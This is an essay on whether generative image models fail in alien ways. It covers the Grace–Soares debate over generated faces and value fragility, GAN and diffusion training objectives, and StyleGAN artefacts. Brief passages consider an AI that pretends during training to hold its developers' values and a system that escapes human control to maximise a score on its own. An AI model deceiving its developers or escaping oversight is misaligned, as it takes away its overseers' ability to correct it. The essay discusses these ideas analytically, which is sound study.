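# Do generative models fail in alien ways? The evidence from GAN and diffusion image generators

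## The dispute over generated faces

A generative image model learns from a collection of images and produces new ones of the same kind. Trained on photographs of faces, it produces photographs of people who never existed. Researchers treat the training images as random draws from a probability distribution, called the training distribution, and a perfect model would draw its new images from that same distribution. Real models do so only roughly, and some of their images are wrong. These might be near misses, such as a face with one odd tooth, or they might be as strange as the images a computer finds when it searches for whatever a trained recogniser rates highest, which often resemble nothing a person would call a face.

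In 2022, people who worry about advanced AI began to argue about generated faces because one of them had used such faces as evidence about what an AI system would learn if trained on human values.

### Grace's argument

Katja Grace runs AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. Her *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) lists what she saw as holes in the argument that superhuman AI threatens human existence. One step in that argument is that an AI with values close but not identical to human values would still bring about a future worth almost nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, defended this step in 2009 under the slogan that value is fragile. He imagined deleting one component of human value and asked what would remain. A mind with every human value except boredom might replay one excellent experience until the end of time. A mind that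 valued the feeling of discovery, but not discovery itself, might feel brilliant forever while finding out nothing.

Grace did not dispute that such deletions could be ruinous. She objected that setting a whole component to zero is an odd test of fragility because it reveals little about the effect of small changes, which are what she expected from a system trained on a great deal of data to mimic something. Human faces are also fragile in Yudkowsky's sense, since a face without a nose no longer looks like a typical face, but systems that learn to imitate faces do not leave out noses.

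Grace's evidence came from thispersondoesnotexist.com, a website that shows visitors a computer-generated face. Synced's *From Faces to Kitties to Apartments* (2019) describes how Phillip Wang built the site on StyleGAN, then the leading face generator, to "raise some public awareness for this technology". Grace reported that almost none of the site's faces had blatantly unusual anatomy, let alone a missing nose. She recalled one exception, a person whose face was neon green goo, and guessed that developers could make such cases quite rare if they cared to. She then showed eight faces from the site with the note "no cherry-picking".

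Eight faces is a small sample. Even if all eight count as clean, a generator that failed on 31 percent of its faces would produce eight clean ones in a row about one time in twenty. Grace's wider claim, that almost none of the faces look wrong, is based on visits she did not count. A later critic of her argument guessed that a million draws from the site would include at least one or two very unrealistic faces. Grace's own goo face suggests a higher rate, since she is very unlikely to have looked at a million faces.

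Other observers agree with Grace about the typical face. Synced noted that many commenters praised the realism, though more than a few found the faces a little creepy. It also reported that players of an online guessing game had learned to spot the fakes by their blurry backgrounds, overly smooth skin and weird ears. People have not become better at it since. *Harnessing Quantitative Creativity to Explore the Uncanny Valley of Synthetic Faces* (Ramaswamy and Chockler, 2026) reports that people generally do badly at telling synthetic faces from real ones, and that even the best automatic detectors score below 0.9 on F1. This measure combines the share of fakes a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. Grace was therefore right about ordinary output, but her evidence cannot show how often rare, gross failures occur.

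She also thought the fragility argument suited the plans of 2009, when people expected to have to write human values down and might leave out boredom, as a child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose. In her view, the argument's defenders had not updated it for deep learning, the training of large neural networks on examples. In an interview for Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, she said that if she had to describe a face in words, the resulting picture might well be horrifying. One of the hosts brought up the genie who grants a badly worded wish to reach a café quickly and kills the passenger on the way. She replied that a trained system is more like a genie who has watched many good trips to the café and then makes another.

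Grace acknowledged limits to this argument. Training on a finite set of examples leaves some gap between what developers want a system to learn and what it does learn, and the faces are evidence that this gap can be small. They are not evidence about a system that comes to understand its situation during training and only pretends to have the values its developers want. Grace allowed that such a system's real values could be almost anything. She had also drawn on machine learning of faces in an earlier post, *But exactly how complex and fragile*, where a commenter doubted the analogy, arguing that a module for understanding human morality "might get totally misinterpreted".

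### Sampling and maximising

The reply to Grace depends on how face generators work. StyleGAN is a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two neural networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers, called the latent, into an image. The discriminator takes either a real photograph or a generated image and outputs a score for how real it looks. During training, the discriminator gets better at telling the two apart, while the generator gets better at producing images that the discriminator scores as real. After training, the generator can make a new face from a new random latent without the discriminator.

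Diffusion models, the other main family, need no discriminator. Developers add random noise to real images and train a network to remove it. The finished model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time until a picture remains. Users can add guidance, which pushes each step towards images that better fit a label or written prompt.

Without guidance, both kinds of model sample, which means they draw an output at random, roughly in proportion to its probability under the model. Maximising means searching for the single output that gets the highest value from some function. Suppose a town keeps a register of 10,000 people's heights, and a clerk has typed an extra digit into ten of the entries. Drawing entries at random will turn up a mistyped one once in a thousand draws on average, but looking up the tallest person will turn one up every time, because the mistyped entries hold the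 largest numbers.

A discriminator may make errors of the same sort, giving very high scores to images unlike any it was trained on. Random draws from a generator would seldom produce such an image, but a determined search for high scores might find little else. The register shows only that good samples do not rule this problem out, and experiments are needed to measure how bad it is for a particular discriminator.

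### The "maximally-facelike" image

Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, replied briefly to Grace's essay on Twitter. On faces he wrote, "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". Asked what he meant, he said he understood Grace to be claiming that AI systems can figure out what a face is. He agreed that they can, but said that if one asks such a system for the most face-like thing possible, the result does not look much like a human face. He called this one objection among many, and he thanked Grace for publishing views that might be unpopular among her colleagues.

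A commenter on the essay found the request confused because "the most face-like thing possible" could mean two things. It could mean the face at the point of highest probability density in the generator's latent space. The latent's numbers usually come from a bell curve centred on zero, so setting them all to zero produces that face. The commenter said it is a perfectly normal human face and posted one from a later version of StyleGAN as proof. The phrase could also mean the image that gets the highest possible face score from a discriminator or some other recogniser. The commenter suspected that Soares meant this and asked why it should matter, since nobody generates faces that way.

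Another participant defended Soares with an example about essays. Someone who wants to write a really good essay looks for the best one, not the most probable one among all the essays people write. Similarly, an AI system that tries to bring about good states of the world needs a function that scores those states. Grace's faces come from a function that turns random numbers into typical examples. A scoring function is harder to get right, because it is used to pick the option with the highest score and so must stay accurate wherever a search for high scores leads. On this view, success at generating typical faces is poor evidence of success at scoring states of the world.

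Supporters of Grace replied that this assumed what it had to prove. One of them argued that if developers trained a system to write business plans for a paperclip factory the way others train GANs to make faces, its mistakes should resemble a face generator's. It would matter little that someone could use the discriminator for a terrifying purpose if nobody did. Soares's side answered that plenty of machine learning does directly optimize a score, and that copying human examples will not by itself produce better-than-human results. This part of the dispute is more about plans and goals than about images.

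Grace told Hear This Idea that she did not quite see the relevance of the maximised face, because people would presumably choose an output that looks right over a maximised one that looks wrong. One of the hosts suggested that people might be unable to choose if a system became powerful enough to escape human control and maximise of its own accord, and Grace agreed that this would be concerning. Grace and Soares therefore disagree less about images than the exchange on Twitter made it seem. A GAN's generator could produce ordinary faces while a search of its discriminator produced monstrous ones, and neither of them would have to retract a claim about images.

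One commenter pointed out that nobody knows what an image would look like if it were adjusted to excite a particular person's face-detecting brain circuits as strongly as possible, and expected it to look pretty eldritch (weird and unearthly) too. If so, a recogniser could fail Soares's test and still have learned what a face is, as people have. Someone replied that cartoons exaggerate facial features without looking eldritch. But cartoonists stop long before any maximum, so cartoons are weak evidence against that prediction.

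### Four terms for what goes wrong

The thread had one word for every badly wrong image, whatever had caused it. It is clearer to separate the causes from the looks.

An inherited error is a flaw that a model copies faithfully from its training data. Soon after Wang's site appeared, a reader on the forum page for Boing Boing's *This Person Does Not Exist* joked that "Someone forgot to take the microphones out of the training data." Nobody there checked the explanation, but it illustrates this kind of error. Photographers often photograph people while they are speaking, so a model trained on those pictures may put a stray microphone in front of a generated chin.

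An approximation error is an output that falls outside the training distribution because the model fits that distribution imperfectly. Jevin West and Carl Bergstrom of the University of Washington, who made the guessing game Which Face Is Real?, collected many examples from StyleGAN in the site's *Learn to spot fake faces at a glance*. One smiling face has three incisors, and another has half a moustache. The photographs of real people would show such things very rarely or never.

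An optimised artefact is an output that scores highly on a learned function but lacks what the function was meant to detect. One of the Hear This Idea hosts mentioned that some recognisers sort pictures of dogs from pictures of cats quite reliably, but that searching for the image they rate most dog-like produces weird, hallucinatory pictures. Such a picture might be a canvas of fur and eyes, with no animal in it, that the recogniser rates as more certainly a dog than any photograph of one.

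These terms describe where an error comes from, while "alien" describes how the output looks. A failure is alien if the output is so unlike the training examples that a person would not recognise it as an attempt at one. An image completely filled with green goo would qualify. An inherited error is never alien, because by definition it resembles something in the training set.

Approximation errors vary in how alien they look. A face with three incisors does not look alien, because anyone can see that the picture is meant to be a smiling person. Other images in West and Bergstrom's collection come closer. Sometimes a second person at the edge of the frame comes out as what they call a "bizarre companion", or fluorescent colours bleed from the background onto the hair or face. Grace's goo face may have been an extreme case of that bleeding, but she gave no picture of it, so nobody can check.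 It was not quite alien, since she still recognised it as somebody's face.

Grace's argument holds only if approximation errors are mild, or at least very rarely alien. Soares's reply is about optimised artefacts. Evidence about one kind of error does not apply to the other without further argument, but in much of the thread people cite one against the other.

### Predictions to test

The participants also made predictions about images. They gave reasons for some but supported few with experiments. Anyone with a trained model can check these predictions, which can be grouped under five questions.

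1. What does the image at the centre of latent space look like? The commenter who answered Soares predicted a normal face, for GANs and diffusion models alike, and supported this with a single picture from a single GAN.

2. What does the densest image in pixel space look like? A generator can spread some regions of latent space thinly over the possible images and crowd others together, so the most probable latent need not give the most probable image. Soares's defender remarked that the most probable essay is one word long, or, if one corrects for length, the same word over and over. If images behave like essays, the densest one would be something blank or monotonous and no face at all.

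3. What does maximising a discriminator give? One commenter expected images at least as weird as those of DeepDream, a Google program from 2015 that alters a picture to excite a recogniser more strongly, and admitted to not having tried it. Another expected "something horrifying". Grace's supporters did not really contest this, and only denied that it mattered.

4. What happens if the discriminator is frozen while the generator trains on? The commenter who mentioned DeepDream predicted that the generator would start to produce weird, nonhuman images. In normal training the discriminator keeps learning from the generator's latest output, and this corrects its mistakes. A frozen discriminator keeps them, and further training rewards the generator for finding them.

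5. Could guidance draw faces from a diffusion model that never saw any? Soares's defender proposed training a model on every kind of image except faces and then using a face recogniser to guide it. The prediction was that good faces would be "really fiddly or impossible" to get. Guidance works, on this account, because the model holds the result close to images it already knows, and here it would know no faces. If the prediction is right, the normal look of guided faces comes mostly from the generative model, and the recogniser contributes much less than the finished picture suggests.

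## What training to imitate rewards and what it permits

Grace's argument depends on a trained model's approximation errors being mild. Training for GANs and diffusion models rewards a smaller gap between two probability distributions, the one behind the training images and the one the model samples from, but doesn't measure how mild the errors are. Below, p(x) is the density of the training distribution at an image x, and q(x) is the model's density at the same image. There are several ways to measure the gap between p and q, and some of these measures barely increase when a model occasionally produces something monstrous.

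### The GAN objective

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, set up training as a game between the two networks. D(x), a number between 0 and 1, is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an image x is real, and G(z) is the generator's image for a latent z. Both networks train on the same quantity:

V(D, G) = E[ln D(x)] + E[ln(1 − D(G(z)))]

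E is the average over real images x in the first term and over random latents z in the second. Training the discriminator raises V, and training the generator lowers it.

Suppose the generator stays fixed while the discriminator becomes as good as possible. Each image x contributes p(x) ln D(x) + q(x) ln(1 − D(x)) to V, so the best output can be worked out for one image at a time. Setting the derivative to zero gives p(x)/D(x) = q(x)/(1 − D(x)), and therefore

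D∗(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

The formula gives 3/4 for an image three times as common among real images as among generated ones, and 0 for an image that the generator makes but that never appears in the data. Where both densities are zero, the formula gives 0/0, and training does not determine what the discriminator outputs.

Putting D∗ back into V shows what the generator minimises. This takes one more definition. The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(a‖b) between two distributions a and b is the average of ln(a(x)/b(x)) over draws from a. It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. If m is the equal mixture (p + q)/2, then D∗ equals p/(2m), and V becomes

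V(D∗, G) = KL(p‖m) + KL(q‖m) − ln 4

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is half the sum of the two KL terms. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to ln 2, about 0.69, for distributions that don't overlap. So the generator does best against an ideal discriminator by matching the training distribution exactly.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this derivation ignores the limits of finite networks. Practice also departs from the derivation because, early in training, the discriminator can reject generated images almost with certainty. The term ln(1 − D) is then nearly flat, so the generator gets little indication of how to improve. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested training the generator to maximise ln D(G(z)) instead.

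Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, showed that with an optimal discriminator, this substitute makes each step follow the gradient of KL(q‖p) − 2 JSD. The JSD term has the wrong sign, so it pushes the two distributions apart, which they say seems like a fault. The KL term penalizes fake-looking images very heavily and the omission of some kinds of real image very lightly. They think this explains why GANs, when training goes well, make good-looking pictures with too little variety.

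### The denoising objective

A diffusion model learns to guess noise. For each training step, the developers' code takes a training image x, picks a noise level at random and mixes the image with noise n, an array of independent draws from a standard bell curve:

y = √a · x + √(1 − a) · n

The number a is near 1 for a lightly noised image and near 0 for one that is almost pure noise. The network f receives y and the noise level and outputs a guess at n. The loss is the average squared error of that guess:

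loss = E‖n − f(y, a)‖²

Many combinations of image and noise could have produced the same y. The best guess of the noise is the average of all the noises that could have produced y, weighted by probability. Dividing that average by −√(1 − a) gives the score function, which is the gradient of the log density of noised images at y. It points in the direction in which that density increases fastest. Sampling follows the learned score in small steps, usually adding a little fresh noise at each.

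In *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models*, Song, Murray and colleagues (2021) linked this loss to likelihood, the density that a model assigns to real images. They proved that KL(p‖q) is at most the sum of two terms. The first is the squared error in the learned score, averaged over noised images and summed over noise levels with certain weights. The second is the divergence between fully noised data and the pure noise from which sampling starts, which is small if the noising goes on long enough. With the same weights, the denoising loss differs from the score error only by a constant, so lowering the loss lowers this upper bound on KL(p‖q). A low KL(p‖q) means a high average log-likelihood for real images.

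The proof holds only for one weighting of the noise levels, and developers often use others because they produce better images. When Song and colleagues switched to the weighting in their theorem, likelihoods improved on every dataset they tried, but a standard measure of image quality got slightly worse. The bound also applies only to the sampler that adds fresh noise. *Maximum Likelihood Training for Score-Based Diffusion ODEs by High-Order Denoising Score Matching* (Lu, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) proves that matching the score is not enough to maximise likelihood for the deterministic version.

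### What a small divergence guarantees

For the question of alien failures, the most direct measure is total variation distance. It is the largest difference, over all possible sets of images, between a set's probability under the data and its probability under the model. If this distance is ε, then every set A satisfies

q(A) ≤ p(A) + ε

An image is alien here if nobody would recognise it as an attempt at a face. Photographs of faces are almost never alien, so the model produces alien images with a probability of at most about ε. If ε is 0.001, that is no more than about one output in a thousand.

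This limits how often alien images occur, but not how they look. A model that gives one face in a thousand an extra incisor can be the same total variation distance from the data distribution as a model that fills one picture in a thousand with green goo.

Driving either training objective low enough would limit alien outputs, because a small KL or Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) implies a small ε. Pinsker's inequality gives ε ≤ √(KL(p‖q)/2), and applying it to both terms of the JSD gives ε ≤ √(2 · JSD).

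There is little sign that training makes KL(p‖q) small enough for Pinsker's inequality to give a useful bound, which requires a divergence below 2 nats. (A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) remark in *A note on the evaluation of generative models* that the log-likelihoods of different models can differ by thousands of nats on images of only 32 by 32 pixels. If one model beats another by 1,000 nats, the worse model's KL(p‖q) is at least 1,000 nats. How far the better model is from the data remains unknown.

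The JSD does no better. Arjovsky and Bottou trained a GAN for 1, 10 and 25 passes through its data, froze each generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch against it. The discriminator's accuracy rose to 100 percent, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps, even after 25 passes, when the generator's samples were already remarkably good. The best possible accuracy at telling two distributions apart is (1 + ε)/2, so perfect accuracy suggests that ε is close to 1, and the guarantee is empty when ε is that large.

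Arjovsky and Bottou give a geometrical explanation. Real and generated images both lie on thin surfaces in the space of all pixel arrays, and two such surfaces practically never coincide over any stretch. A sharp enough discriminator can therefore separate them perfectly, however close together they are. The JSD is then at its maximum of ln 2 and both KL divergences are infinite, even if no person could tell the pictures apart.

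### A model that emits garbage one time in a hundred

A model can also have a small divergence from the training distribution and still produce some terrible images. If it samples from the training distribution p 99 percent of the time and from another distribution r the rest of the time, its output distribution is q = 0.99p + 0.01r. Even if r consists entirely of images that never occur in the data, such as television static, the total variation distance between p and q is only 0.01.

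Maximum-likelihood training minimises the divergence KL(p‖q), which is an average over real images. On every real image q is 0.99 times p, so the divergence is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats per image. It would be lower still if the garbage distribution r overlapped with the data. The appearance of the garbage images doesn't affect the divergence, because the average includes only real images.

Theis and colleagues, using an argument they credit to van den Oord and Dambre, considered a model that produces garbage 99 percent of the time and good images 1 percent. Its log-likelihood is at most ln 100, or about 4.61 nats, lower than that of the good model alone. Differences between real models are far larger. Song and colleagues' best likelihood on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, was 2.83 bits for each of the 3,072 colour values in an image. Replacing 99 percent of that model's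 output with static would raise the figure by at most about 0.002 bits.

Producing good samples also doesn't guarantee a high likelihood. Theis and colleagues describe a model that stores plausible images and returns them with imperceptible noise. Its samples look great, but its likelihood on new photographs is very poor. They conclude that likelihood and the look of samples are largely independent.

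The JSD compares each distribution with their mixture, which here is 0.995p + 0.005r. The term for real images is −ln 0.995, about 0.0050 nats. The term for generated images is 0.99 ln(0.99/0.995) + 0.01 ln 2, about 0.0019 nats. Their average is about 0.0035 nats, half a percent of the maximum. A garbage image counts for at most ln 2 in the average over generated images, however bizarre it is.

KL(q‖p), often called the reverse KL divergence, averages log(q/p) over the model's own output. On a garbage image p is zero and the ratio q/p is infinite, so any amount of garbage makes the divergence infinite. Reverse KL penalizes omissions much less. A model that perfectly reproduced half of the training distribution and omitted the rest would have a reverse KL of ln 2, while its KL(p‖q) would be infinite.

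Theis and colleagues illustrated the contrast by fitting a single round bell curve to points from several clusters. Minimising KL(p‖q) spread the curve over all the clusters and the empty space between them, while minimising the JSD placed it on one cluster and missed the rest. A model too simple to match its data makes different mistakes depending on the objective, and the KL(p‖q) fit produces more samples unlike any of the data.

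GAN training could still remove the garbage. For the 1 percent model, the optimal discriminator outputs 1/1.99, about 0.503, on a normal image and exactly 0 on garbage. It therefore barely distinguishes 99 percent of the generator's output from real images, but identifies the rest with certainty. If the generator trains to maximise ln D, its loss on a normal image is −ln 0.503, about 0.69. If a discriminator trained in practice gives a garbage image a one-in-a-million chance of being real, the loss on that image is 13.8, twenty times as large. Garbage adds little to the JSD, but the generator's updates come from individual images, and garbage images can have a large effect on them.

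The discriminator can steer the generator away from a garbage image only if its output varies around that image. Otherwise the generator has no direction in which to improve. Garbage images also have to appear often enough for the discriminator to learn what they look like, which is unlikely if they make up one image in a million.

Experimental evidence indicates that discriminators detect their generator's mistakes. In *Discriminator Rejection Sampling* (2018), Azadi, Olsson and colleagues trained a GAN on points from 25 tight clusters in a plane. About 70 percent of its samples landed within four standard deviations of a cluster centre. They then discarded samples at random, with a higher probability for those the trained discriminator rated less real. The share near a cluster rose to 90 percent, and no additional clusters were lost. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand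 categories, the rejected pictures were less recognisable as belonging to any one category.

So the discriminator contained information about errors that the generator had not corrected. Azadi and colleagues suggest that producing a distribution may be harder than detecting another network's errors in producing it. They also mention that developers may stop training too early.

### Why errors may stay near the data

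The hypothetical 1 percent model shows that a low divergence permits alien output, but a neural network does not make its mistakes by mixing in arbitrary pictures. A GAN's generator is a continuous function, so a small enough change in the latent changes the image only slightly. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved in a straight line between two latents, one handwritten digit gradually turned into another. A generator that made static for 1 percent of its latents and clean faces for the others would have to change abruptly at the border, and some latents there would produce pictures partway between static and a face.

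The architecture also limits which images a generator can produce. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that, for common kinds of network, the outputs lie on surfaces with no more dimensions than the latent. StyleGAN's latent has 512 numbers, while its full-sized faces have about three million colour values, so it can produce only a tiny fraction of possible pictures. This limit does not make those pictures resemble faces, since an untrained generator is just as smooth and produces only garbage. Smoothness can even cause errors, because a continuous generator has to produce points in the gaps when the data fall into separate clusters. This may account for some of the stray points in Azadi and colleagues' experiment.

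The theory of diffusion models usually starts from the manifold hypothesis, which holds that natural images of a given kind lie on a thin, curved surface, the data manifold, within the much larger space of pixel arrays. Late in sampling, when the remaining noise has a small standard deviation σ, a picture at distance d from this surface is pulled back towards it with a strength of about d/σ², which grows without limit as σ shrinks. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) reports that trained models show this growth too.

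If the learned score is wrong by an amount e, the picture settles roughly eσ² from the surface, where the pull toward the surface balances the error. When σ is 0.01, even an error of 100 moves the picture only 0.01 off the surface. No comparable pull holds the picture in place along the surface. In those directions, the score reflects only which images are more common, and a modest error can outweigh it.

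*When Scores Learn Geometry* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) shows that as the noise level σ goes to zero, samples stay on the data surface as long as the score error grows more slowly than 1/σ². To get the frequencies right as well, the error has to shrink to zero. Otherwise, the model may learn any smooth distribution on the surface. For example, it could produce only faces but get the proportion wearing glasses badly wrong.

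Their proof assumes that the data lie exactly on a smooth surface without edges. It also assumes a limit on the error at every point, whereas training controls only the average error. Finally, it takes the error of the finished distribution as given and does not track how errors build up from step to step.

Pidstrigach (2022) gave an earlier proof of this kind in *Score-Based Generative Models Detect Manifolds*, along with a demonstration. He computed the exact score for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, then introduced an error by adding the same constant to every entry. Sampling still returned pictures almost identical to training images, but it now favoured those that were mostly white. Subtracting the constant instead favoured those that were mostly black.

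A network that minimised its loss perfectly would learn the score of the training set, and its samples would be copies of training images. Pidstrigach proved that a network also memorises its data if its error relative to that score is bounded. A model that makes new faces must therefore have an unbounded error. The reassuring result applies to such a model only if its score is close enough to the score of the true distribution of faces, which nobody can compute.

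Two more papers suggest that trained models may meet this condition. Shen, Hsieh and He argue in *Manifold Generalization Provably Proceeds Memorization in Diffusion Models* that a coarsely learned score can produce new images because it captures the shape of the surface and loses the fine detail of the distribution. *Score-based generative models learn manifold-like structures with constrained mixing* (2023) examined a trained network's output directly. A true score is always the gradient of some function. The network's output departed from this only along the surface, and it stayed close to the true score in directions leading off the surface.

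Chandramoorthy and de Clercq (NeurIPS 2025) give the broadest analysis in *When and how can inexact generative models still sample from the data manifold?*, which covers any generator that turns noise into images in a series of steps. They ask when errors in those steps move samples along the support of the data but not away from it, a property they call robustness of the support.

For their first result, they start from a model that reproduces the data exactly, add a very small error to every step and calculate the change in the final density. To first order, the change at an image x is p(x) multiplied by a sum of terms from the individual steps, so it is zero where the data have zero density. The result requires smooth steps and errors close to zero. The 1 percent model does not contradict it, because no tiny, smooth adjustment to the steps of an exact model would produce that model. The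 result is weaker where p(x) is small but not zero, because the sum can be large.

Their second result describes a mechanism. If someone nudges a half-finished picture, some directions of nudge grow by the end of sampling and others die away. Chandramoorthy and de Clercq call a model aligned if the directions that grow most run along the data's support. An error then turns one plausible image into another. They prove that an exact model which contracts distances overall is aligned if its final phase meets three conditions:

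- Along the most sensitive directions, the steps stretch distances more than they shrink them.
- The motion along those directions is close to linear.
- Motion along the support and motion towards it have almost no influence on each other.

The last steps pull samples onto the data from all sides. A model can keep its alignment despite small, smooth errors. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and how often real generators meet them is unknown.

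The experiments mostly favour diffusion models. Chandramoorthy and de Clercq took a pretrained CIFAR-10 model and added an error of 0.1 to its score at every step. The pictures looked no different, and the likelihood stayed about the same even with errors of size 1. They also altered a finished handwritten digit directly. A change along the most sensitive direction gave another recognisable digit, while a change of the same size along the hundredth most sensitive gave visible artefacts. So errors that move a picture away from the data would visibly damage it if sampling did not suppress them.

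Other generators suppress them less well. Flow matching, a relative of diffusion, trains a network to move noise to data along paths that the developers choose in advance. On a toy dataset of two crescents, every flow-matching model that Chandramoorthy and de Clercq tried looked less robust than a diffusion model, and one variant did not seem robust at all, even though all of these models had learned to imitate the data quite accurately. Robustness therefore depends on how a model gets from noise to an image as well as on how well it imitates.

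These theorems measure distance in pixel values, which is a poor guide to how similar two images look. When Theis and colleagues shifted 28-by-28-pixel windows cut from CIFAR-10 photographs, a shift of two pixels was enough to make a different training picture the nearest one, although a person would hardly notice the change. Conversely, a third incisor or a missing nose alters only a small patch of a portrait, so a face with either flaw could lie fairly close to the surface of real faces. The theorems would rule out such flaws only if they guaranteed a distance too small to see, and none of them gives a figure for how far a trained face generator's images are from that surface.

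## The errors of GAN generators

GANs are no longer the leading image generators. The online essay *GANs Didn't Fail, They Were Abandoned* describes how diffusion models overtook them from 2021 onwards, as did autoregressive models, which predict a picture one piece at a time. It argues that researchers lost interest in GANs without showing that the method had reached a limit. The results below are therefore mostly of historical interest, but they concern the kind of generator that made Grace's faces, and engineers have traced several of the errors to a specific cause.

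### Droplets, fixed teeth and sticking fur

StyleGAN starts from a 4-by-4 grid and doubles its size until it reaches 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. At each size the network holds a stack of grids called feature maps, each recording how strongly some feature is present at each place. The latent controls the picture through scaling factors that strengthen some maps and weaken others, sometimes by a factor of ten or more. To stop strong maps from dominating the later layers, the original StyleGAN normalised every map by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. This also erased any information in the maps' relative strengths.

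Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, traced a blob resembling a water droplet, found in most StyleGAN images, to the generator's normalisation step. Even when the finished picture looked clean, the blob was present in the feature maps from the 64-by-64 size upwards. They think it gave the network a way around the normalisation. If a 64-by-64 map has a standard deviation of 1 and the network adds a single spike of 640, the standard deviation rises to about 10, and dividing by it leaves the rest of the map a tenth as strong. The height of the spike therefore controls the strength of the rest of the map, and the spike appears in the picture as a droplet.

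When Karras and colleagues removed the normalisation, the droplets disappeared completely. The original generator depended on them, however. In perhaps one image in a thousand, no droplet formed, the facial features became too strong in the next layers, and the picture was severely corrupted.

Their new version, StyleGAN2, works out how strong a map should be from the network's weights alone. If the inputs to a layer are independent and have a standard deviation of 1, its output map j has a standard deviation of

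σⱼ = √( Σ (sᵢ · w)² )

Here w is a weight that feeds map j, sᵢ is the scaling factor for that weight's input map, and the sum covers all such weights. StyleGAN2 divides the weights by σⱼ. A spike in the picture cannot change σⱼ, so the spike no longer has any use.

Droplets are approximation errors, because photographs of faces do not contain them. A face with a droplet on it is still plainly a face. The corrupted pictures are also approximation errors, and of all the flaws that engineers have described in StyleGAN's faces, they are the most likely to include an alien failure.

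A second flaw came from the training schedule. StyleGAN used progressive growing, in which the network first learns to make 8-by-8 pictures and then gains layers for larger ones. In videos made by changing the latent gradually, the head turned but the teeth kept facing the camera, and eyes and teeth stayed in one place before jumping to another. Karras and colleagues believe this happened because each size served for a while as the final output, so its layers learned to produce the finest detail their grid could hold, which made it harder for later layers to shift features smoothly. StyleGAN2 trains all its layers from the start and adds up a contribution from each size, so no smaller size ever has to serve as the final output. The small sizes still dominate early in training, and the large ones take over later.

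StyleGAN2 had a subtler fault of the same kind. In *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2021) call it texture sticking. They averaged many images from a small neighbourhood around one latent. If fur moved with the animal, the average would be blurry, but much of it was sharp because the hairs had stayed at the same pixels. They attribute this to aliasing, the false patterns that arise when a grid is too coarse for the detail on it. Each time the network enlarges a grid, faint traces of the old grid remain, and training can amplify them into fixed coordinates that the network uses to place texture.

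StyleGAN3, which they built in response, filters these traces out much more strongly. It temporarily enlarges each grid before any operation that creates new fine detail, then filters the result and shrinks it again. It also computes a margin beyond the picture's edges so that the borders contain no information about position. They tested it by shifting the generator's input and measuring how closely the output shifted with it. On faces, the squared error was nearly 40,000 times smaller than StyleGAN2's, while a standard measure of image quality barely changed.

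Texture sticking is not visible in a single still, which may be a faultless portrait, so it hardly counts as a wrong image. In StyleGAN3, the teeth still did not move correctly when the head turned. The 2021 paper left the discriminator unchanged and suggests that it may happen to give higher scores to front teeth at certain pixels. If so, training has fitted the generator to an irrelevant quirk of the discriminator. The misplaced teeth would then be similar to an optimised artefact but milder, since the picture still contains a face.

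*Efficient Image Generation with Variadic Attention Heads* (2022) reports bands across the skin in nearly every picture in StyleGAN3's curated gallery. StyleGAN2's samples did not show this banding. The paper also reports one StyleGAN3 portrait with almost hexagonal patterns in the glasses and no eyelashes.

### Objects that go missing

All these flaws add or misplace something in a picture. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) looked for what generators leave out. They ran a segmentation network, which labels each pixel as one of 336 kinds of object, on 10,000 generated scenes and 10,000 photographs, then compared the area each kind covered. Progressive GAN, StyleGAN's predecessor, was trained on photographs of churches, and its scenes contained too few people, cars and fences. StyleGAN's bedrooms had about the right amount of bed, curtain and cushion, but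 too few doors, wardrobes and people.

Bau and colleagues also summarised the mismatch between the object statistics of real and generated images as a single distance. Two samples of real bedroom photographs were 5.6 apart. The distance from real photographs was 22.6 for StyleGAN's bedrooms, 85.2 for Progressive GAN's, and 428.4 for those of an older model, WGAN-GP.

A low count for people might only mean that the generator draws them too badly for the segmentation network to recognize. To check, Bau and colleagues took photographs containing people and searched for the closest image to each that the generator's later layers could produce. These layers can make any image that the whole generator can, so anything they cannot reproduce is also beyond the whole generator. The search reconstructed the generator's own images almost perfectly, but its reconstructions of photographs omitted large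 human figures and the parallel lines of a fence. The scene looked as though nobody had been standing there, with no distorted people or patches of noise in the image.

We would expect omissions like these from an objective that penalizes fake-looking images heavily and missing kinds of image lightly. In *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018), Li and Malik give another reason, citing a proof by Arora and colleagues that a discriminator of realistic size cannot in general detect missing kinds of image. Neither reason explains which objects are left out. Bau and colleagues point out that the church generator neglected people but handled fountains better, even though people are more common in the photographs.

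The missing people resemble the missing nose that Grace said does not happen, and the deletion of boredom that Yudkowsky imagined, because a whole component is gone. But every portrait in the training data has a nose, so a discriminator can learn to reject any face without one. Many church photographs have nobody in them, so the absence of people is no reason to reject a picture. The error is in how often people appear across the whole collection. None of the four terms fits it, because they describe single outputs, and each of these outputs may be a good picture of a church. Grace's claim therefore holds for components that every example contains, but not for those that only some examples contain. Looking at samples one at a time, as she did, would not reveal that a component of the second kind had disappeared.

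### Companions, earrings and captions

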